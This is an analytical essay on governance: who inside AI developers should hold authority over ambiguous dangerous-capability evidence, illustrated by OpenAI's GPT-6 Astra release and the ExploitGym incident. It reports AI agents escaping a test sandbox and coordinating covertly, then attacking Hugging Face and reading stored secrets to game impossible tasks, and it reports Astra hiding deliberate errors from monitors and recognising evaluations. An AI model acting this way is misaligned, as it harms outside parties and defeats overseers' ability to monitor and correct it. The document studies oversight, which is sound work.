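# Who should hold authority over ambiguous safety evidence inside AI developers

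## Ambiguous safety evidence and the power to decide on it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Often the results are ambiguous, and informed people inside the company read the same scores and disagree about whether the model has become dangerous or whether its safeguards are good enough. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, add protections or wait, while the planned release date approaches and rivals prepare their own releases.

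Who should hold that power, and on what terms, is a question about how to organise a company. Banks, aircraft makers, space agencies and the organisations that run drug trials faced versions of it long before AI developers did, and have answered it in different ways.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Specialists start from a threat scenario, such as a person with little training trying to produce a virus, and work out how that person might proceed and where they would get stuck. Evaluators then test the model on those points.

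The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release; if the new model is consistently weaker, testing can end there. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test the model for one skill, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, that experts believe novices lack and would need to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe version of a long stretch of the task, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model helps.

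The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. Nobody can test for such a level directly, since no company will have a novice build a real pathogen. OpenAI therefore gives many of its tests an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level.

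One model can score above some of these thresholds and below others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports scores on three tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 41% on questions about published protocols, below an indicative threshold of 54%, and 48% on a similar test built from unpublished protocols, above a threshold of 36%. It scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, below a threshold of 80%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and counting each refusal as correct raises the score to 90%. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests because they may no longer distinguish between strong models.

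### Why the results are often unclear

Every such test is a substitute for a harm that nobody can stage, and how well it represents that harm is a matter of opinion. For its highest biology threshold, OpenAI had Astra predict how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein. The company called setting an indicative threshold for this task "difficult" and settled on 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. The score is fairly good evidence about Astra's ability at protein prediction, but its implications for designing a pathogen depend on how far one trusts the test as a substitute.

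Two studies from February 2026 show how much the choice of test can affect the result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

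The laboratory trial is less reassuring than it first looks, because its percentages stand for four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few to show much in either direction. The novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). A company executive could accurately cite this trial as a reason to release a model or to hold it back.

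A second difficulty is that a test finds only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example involving GPT-4 Turbo. In one set of tests, the model exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. Another team gave it better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. Although a good result proves an ability, a poor one may therefore only reflect the testers' methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, accordingly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can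 do.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill.

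It is less certain whether models act on the recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Outside evaluators have still discounted their own results. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

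Even with perfect measurements, people could still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the wording is open to interpretation. OpenAI defines its "High" level by capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", without settling what counts as significant. Definitions of the harm also differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models and deciding on safeguards, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the line for a single incident at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such policies, criticises OpenAI's risk tolerances as vague and notes that they include no probabilities. Readers also found Anthropic's threshold for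 AI that speeds up AI research unclear, so Anthropic (2026) issued a clearer definition in April 2026, about five weeks after publishing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk.

### "Cannot be ruled out" and the burden of proof

Test results may show that a model has a dangerous capability, show with enough confidence that it lacks the capability, or do neither. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, reserves the terms "rule in" and "rule out" for thresholds that justify high confidence, and treats other results as suggestive evidence that needs support from other evidence.

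The easiest way to rule out a capability is to show that the model fails a very easy test. This worked for weaker models, but Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the uncertainty, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies were complete.

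When the evidence stays ambiguous, the outcome depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed or those who want to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they lean towards caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of hacking ability in Astra. Anthropic says it has put the relevant safeguards in place in such cases.

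This is a real constraint, but a narrower one than it sounds, because crossing a threshold commits a developer to stronger safeguards and does not cancel the release. Somebody must then judge whether the residual risk, which remains even with those safeguards in place, is acceptable. A strict rule would also be hard to follow at that stage. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can never establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If they are right, a company that released only what it had proved harmless would release nothing. In practice, every developer leaves some of the question to judgement.

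### Five decision rights

People can hold quite different powers over such a judgement, and job titles are a poor guide to which. Five are worth separating:

- *Advise*: to make a recommendation that the decider may reject. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of its staff, makes recommendations on whether a model's risks are acceptable.
- *Decide*: to make the final choice to proceed or not. A chief executive who approves a release after hearing from the safety staff has this right.
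- *Veto*: to block a proposal without being able to approve it alone. An engineer whose signature a launch requires can keep the rocket on the ground.
- *Stop*: to halt something already under way. OpenAI's monitoring system for Astra pages staff who can shut down a running task.
- *Review*: to examine a decision or its evidence and report on it, usually afterwards. Anthropic's policy provides, in certain circumstances, for outside experts to publish reviews of its risk reports.

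The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it, and make clear who is accountable for decisions based on the assessment. Separation alone only lets the assessors advise. Without a veto, an independent team can be overruled every time, even when its evidence is excellent.

### Why the holder matters: an illustration

A small model with invented numbers shows how two honest deciders can read the same evidence and choose differently. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model now leads to a harm of size *H*, let *D* be the cost of delay, and suppose for the moment that waiting would prevent the harm. Society as a whole should wait when

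*pH* > *D*.

If the probability of harm *p* is 5%, the harm *H* is $10 billion and the cost of delay *D* is $100 million, then the expected harm is $500 million. That is five times the cost of delay, so waiting is right. But a company that would bear all of the cost of delay and only a tenth of the harm, because most of the losses would fall on strangers, would expect to lose $50 million by releasing and $100 million by waiting, so it would release.

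With these figures society should wait whenever *p* is above 1%, while the company waits only when *p* is above 10%. If the tests could show that *p* was a hundredth of a percent, or fifty percent, it would hardly matter who decided. Ambiguous evidence is evidence that leaves room for estimates of 2% and of 8%, and across that whole range the company's interest points one way and society's the other. More generally, a decider who bears a share *d* of the cost of delay and a share *h* of the harm will wait when

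*p* > (*d*/*h*) × (*D*/*H*),

which matches society's rule only when the two shares are equal.

The same formula is a reason not to give the decision to people who lose nothing by waiting. For them *d* is zero, so any risk is enough to hold a model back. If better evidence lowered *p* to 0.5%, the expected harm would be $50 million, half the cost of delay, and society should want the release. A safety committee whose members would be blamed for an accident but not for lost time would still say no. Lost time can also do damage. OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them, and a delay postpones that help.

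Waiting may also prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents a fraction *r*, the condition for waiting becomes *rpH* > *D*, and in the example waiting stops being worthwhile once *r* falls below one fifth. That could happen if a rival already offers an equally capable model, or if the extra study takes so long that nobody uses the model by the time it ends. Whoever decides therefore needs to consider what a delay would achieve as well as how large the risk is.

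### Five questions for any arrangement

An organisation chart does not show the shares *d* and *h*. Five questions help to find them and to check whether a decision right would work when someone needed it. The same questions apply to a bank or a flight-test programme as well as to an AI developer.

1. Who appoints and removes the decider? A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss pays a personal price for refusing the chief executive's launch.
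2. Who sees the raw evidence? A board member who hears that Astra scored 63% on a test with a threshold of 80%, and one who hears 90%, will come away with different views of the same result.
3. What happens by default when people disagree? If the release goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, the burden of proof lies on the doubters, whatever the written policy says about caution.
4. How fast can the body act? A committee that meets every few months can review a policy, but it cannot stop a test that goes wrong overnight.
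5. What does proceeding or waiting cost it? The cost may be money, a career or a reputation, and the decider may bear it for an accident, for a missed launch, for both or for neither.

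## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra: an advisory group and a chief executive who decides

OpenAI gives the final say over a new model to its chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone he designates. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The hardest known test of this arrangement came in August and September 2026, when the company prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the highest danger level in its policy.

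### From test scores to a decision

That policy is the April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches "High". A model that reaches "Critical" creates a kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

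The procedure has seven steps:

1. *Automated tests.* Staff run a set of automated tests, each with an indicative threshold. They try to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could, using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests.
2. *Capabilities Report.* Staff send SAG the results, with anything that affects how to read them.
3. *First review.* SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The scores inform this judgement but do not settle it, since SAG also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests are.
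4. *Deeper study, if SAG wants it.* SAG can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.
5. *Safeguards Report.* For a model over a threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk.
6. *Recommendation.* SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes.
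7. *Decision.* OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

None of these steps specifies what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The closest rule is that OpenAI will start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. The policy therefore does not require OpenAI to treat an unresolved question as a crossed threshold, as it did with Astra, and the company's leaders could drop this practice without changing the policy.

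The standard for safeguards is just as open to interpretation. SAG can recommend release when it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework never quantifies that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

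OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its public posts on Astra.

### Who has the power

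Under an appendix on decision-making, "OpenAI Leadership" (the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates) makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision that SAG itself needs to make.

SAG can therefore only advise. The appendix states that leadership can decide without SAG's participation and that SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". A company could sensibly want such a clause, because a committee that could hold up a launch by never finishing its review would have an unintended veto, and in an emergency the company might need to act before the group could meet. But delay is also the main leverage an adviser without a veto can have. If SAG thinks the evidence is too thin and wants another month, the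 chief executive can decline to wait.

The chief executive answers for revenue and launch dates as well as for safety, and so bears much of the burden of a delay. SAG's members are employees who depend on the chief executive for their places in the group. An advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person is responsible for the outcome. Anthropic requires its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve such decisions jointly.

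The main check on the chief executive is the board, which can reverse a decision after its Safety and Security Committee has reviewed it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major release but does not promise to publish SAG's advice, so the public may never learn that the chief executive overruled it.

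### August 2026: a threshold that OpenAI could not rule out

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks (known as "zero-day" exploits) without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

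OpenAI had already slowed its work when this question arose. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Astra was not involved in the attack, but the pause covered some of its training.

The finding on Astra came on the evening of August 6, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and OpenAI announced it the next day. The company paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It began automatically monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

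According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, made the scale of the slowdown clearer. The company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it conducted smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. A "significant number" of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and safety research was to move first. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great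 cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, its closest competitor, did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one.

It is harder to say how much of that delay the framework caused. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. An earlier report, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), described the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns and quoted the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".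 OpenAI had just suffered a public and embarrassing failure of containment, so it had strong reasons to slow down whatever its policy required. The Astra case is therefore weaker evidence about the procedure than it would have been without that incident.

### From designation to release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out on September 3, four weeks after the first finding.

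By then, the evidence on Astra's abilities was much stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to attack the program.

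The company therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and in the process found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Security experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra took over a computer when the browser opened a single file, and combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

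The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while the expert tests that OpenAI described on September 1 involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used that wording to argue against the designation, but it did not.

The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI adds other defences, including programs that screen requests and answers. It also gave models very hard tasks to see whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

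OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. In its release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), the company acknowledged that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors. The system card describes tests in which staff told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. On one set of questions, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but almost all of Sol's. If Astra tried this covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had limited time with the model, concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so.

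OpenAI answered that Astra mostly did these things when testers told it to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. A monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack in one version of the cheating test. These points are reasonable, but they rely heavily on good behaviour in tests that Astra can often recognise as tests. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

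So the decision to release depended on how to weigh Astra's good conduct against its ability to conceal bad conduct. Informed people could disagree about that, and the framework leaves this kind of residual risk to the chief executive.

OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra was Critical in biology, a decision that attracted less attention. It retired two of its three tests for the Critical level and added three new ones, with provisional thresholds. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, though it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one that involved predicting whether altered viral shells would assemble properly. On a test of evading biological screening run by SecureBio, a non-profit, Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks, but SecureBio's reviewers were unsure that the answer would work in practice. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in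 biology. That was a defensible reading of the scores, which were well short of those in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had chosen the tests and set the thresholds itself.

### What OpenAI restricted

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but that OpenAI was blocking it from creating working attacks for the time being. A small group of testers got full access. Forlini reported that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

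These limits had a financial cost for OpenAI, which, according to Forlini, regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by defenders on fixing weaknesses. But restricting one set of abilities let OpenAI release the rest of the model to the public without waiting until it was ready to offer everything. Such staged access is often the most valuable option for a company that must choose between delay and risk.

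### Who made each determination

OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 attribute every finding to "we". In the system card's section on preparedness, OpenAI likewise writes that "we determined" Astra had reached the Critical level. Press reports are only a little more specific. Forlini quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, on the pause in training, and the later report quotes an unnamed spokesperson on the release.

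Under the framework, SAG was supposed to assess Astra's abilities and safeguards and send a recommendation to Altman or a delegate, who would then decide. These accounts don't show whether SAG recommended release, whether its members agreed, or whether anyone asked for more time. The framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to approve the decision, though the company's board could have reversed it.

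It is also unclear who prepared the evidence. In mid-August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July, weeks before the finding on Astra, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An advisory group depends on the quality of the reports it receives, so it matters who prepared them even if SAG itself did not change.

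### How far the policy constrained the company

The case for OpenAI is that it acted while the evidence was still uncertain. In early August it treated Astra as if it had crossed the threshold, stopped a good deal of valuable work, told the public and the government, and kept its most ambitious training run on hold for weeks. It could have carried on as normal until it had firmer results. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised OpenAI's change from a non-profit-controlled company to a public benefit corporation, counts the pause as an example of the framework working.

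The case against begins with the framework OpenAI published in April 2025. OpenAI had no Critical models then, and it wrote that it expected to update the document before it had one. The framework describes in some detail what safeguards a High model might need and how to check them. For a Critical model, it only instructs the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not updated the framework when it designated Astra. Not For Private Gain noted that the document was then 17 months old, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year, and argued that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need".

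OpenAI could reply that the instruction requires it to specify the safeguards, but not necessarily in a new edition of the framework. The August posts described stricter isolation, monitoring and access controls in some detail. On this view, the company halted the work that fell short of the new requirements and resumed it once it complied, which is roughly how the framework was meant to work.

The reply is fair, but it does not answer the main objection. A standard written in advance constrains the people who later want to release a model. If the same people write the standard after building the model, they can fit it to what they can achieve by the launch date, without any dishonesty and perhaps without noticing. OpenAI also never fully halted Astra's development, since smaller training runs continued throughout. And because it announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that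 the safeguards were adequate, Astra was never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially insufficient for release. The instruction to halt therefore never applied to a model that OpenAI had formally designated Critical.

On the available evidence, the policy made OpenAI slower and more careful, but left it free to decide when it had been careful enough. A chief executive less worried about cyberattacks, or under more pressure from a rival's launch, could have followed the same steps and released Astra in mid-August.

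OpenAI is also under little legal pressure to keep its commitment to halt. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal compliance and describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain points out that California's penalties apply to breaches of the Frontier Governance Framework, which omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level.

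### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had faced a similar question of interpretation six months earlier and decided in favour of release. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, before OpenAI uses a model at that level widely inside the company, it must have safeguards against misalignment, which here means the model taking harmful actions on its own initiative.

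According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that were also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning they could carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. He writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that had itself criticised the release.

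The text fits the critics' reading better. In the table of requirements, the safeguards against misalignment apply to any model at the High level in cybersecurity, with no further condition. The mention of autonomy is in a neighbouring column that explains why the risk is serious. A second table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in any category. That requirement appears in a row about long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading some support, but it is the less natural reading.

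The dispute was about who bore the burden of proof. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that a Safeguards Report can include. Critics read the framework as requiring OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long periods, or else protect against the possibility that it could. OpenAI thought the safeguards became necessary only once someone had shown that the model could. The company also said that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Without one, nobody could prove that the model had the ability or that it lacked it, so the choice of reading determined whether the safeguards were required.

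The wording of the framework did not change between February and August. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, however, the strength of the evidence had changed and the July attack was a recent memory. Under the same procedure, the same final decision-maker resolved one doubt in favour of release and the other in favour of delay.

### Whether OpenAI has revised the framework

OpenAI has acknowledged that the framework needs work. On August 18 it promised to "evolve" the document to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", the kind of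 organised, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI offered initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its Preparedness Framework. The items on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include a new tool for stopping AI workloads and a cybersecurity product called GPT-6 Cyber, but no new version of the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes how the company uses isolation, alignment tests and monitoring from training through to release. The published rules on who decides are still those of April 2025.

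## OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face: who could stop a running test

OpenAI had weeks to decide what to do about Astra, but when a warning arrives during a test, there may be only hours to act, and the decision may fall to an on-call engineer. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the preceding weeks, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

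The Preparedness Framework's procedure hardly applies while a test is running, because the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive become involved only once there are results to discuss.

Most of what the public knows about the human decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. For that investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, mainly studying what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so they could not check OpenAI's account of who knew what.

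### Two warnings before the server failed

On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents replied, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it had the authority to stop the work.

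The work could plausibly have continued because signs of trouble can resemble normal behavior. Models in training often look for shortcuts, and OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want them to find one. Some runs let agents talk to each other, and some allowed limited internet access, so an agent doing either in a run that didn't allow it could look like a configuration error.

A clearer warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely correct and came two weeks before the breach, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

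OpenAI did not give the responders' reasons, but some are easy to guess. ExploitGym asks agents to hack into software, so an alarm about hacking is weaker evidence of trouble there than elsewhere. OpenAI would also have lost time and safety information by stopping. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

It isn't clear whether the on-call staff had the power to decide if the run should stop. OpenAI wrote that they "advised" against stopping it, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they "determined" it could continue. If they were only advisers, someone else made the decision, and OpenAI has not identified that person.

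### The restart on July 7

Late on July 4, the server failed under the load of agent activity. The next day, responders discovered an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

This was probably the easiest point to stop the tests, because they were already interrupted and someone only had to withhold approval to restart them. The leaders handling the incident could interrupt other people's work, since they were able to take a shared research server out of service. But according to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The internal team had seen it in May, and the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

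The incident looked to the leaders like a software flaw that their staff had found and repaired. Restarting was reasonable on that view. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed, which would have suggested that the repair was working. The rebuild had also wiped the message board as a side effect.

The repair did not remove the agents' reason to look for a way out. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were ones none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents facing an apparently impossible task kept searching for other ways to get a passing score. They reached the internet again early on July 8 and had a new message board running later that day.

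OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the rules were unclear in July.

### The breach and the week after it

METR found that by July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Staff could have ended the test at any time then, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have known of any reason to.

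OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but it may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour.

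Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials connected to OpenAI's software server. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, and responders had to work out that an ExploitGym run had caused it. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the security tool.

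On July 20, a week after the main intrusion ended, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

### What was unclear before anyone knew the outcome

Anyone who already knows about the breach will find the earlier warnings obvious. OpenAI's own view seems to vary. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post that they "should have". At the time, staff faced several open questions:

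- *Was communication between agents dangerous?* OpenAI trains some models to work together, and notes about a missing file are not in themselves a threat.
- *Was the scanning on June 27 an escape or part of the test?* Responders had to judge how far agents could go in a test that rewarded hacking.
- *Would agents harm an outside company?* OpenAI described the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Its investigation found that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI did not say whether anyone knew that then.
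- *Did the server failure reveal a software flaw or a problem with the models?* It revealed both, but the flaw was easier to see and to fix.
- *How often did similar alarms turn out to be harmless?* If staff had correctly dismissed hundreds of them, the advice of June 27 looks much less careless than if this was the first. OpenAI did not give a number in its report.

The on-call advice was defensible given these doubts, although the responders knew enough to justify at least a short pause. It is harder to excuse the failure to tell the leaders handling a compromised server that agents had been using it to communicate. Reporting that did not require anyone to foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

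### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alarms. The monitoring system now pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also stop it sooner.

In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, unresolved doubt is enough to stop a run. An engineer who pauses one no longer has to argue that the danger outweighs the lost research time. Instead, a research team that wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. The time limit also prevents a run from continuing by default during a long investigation.

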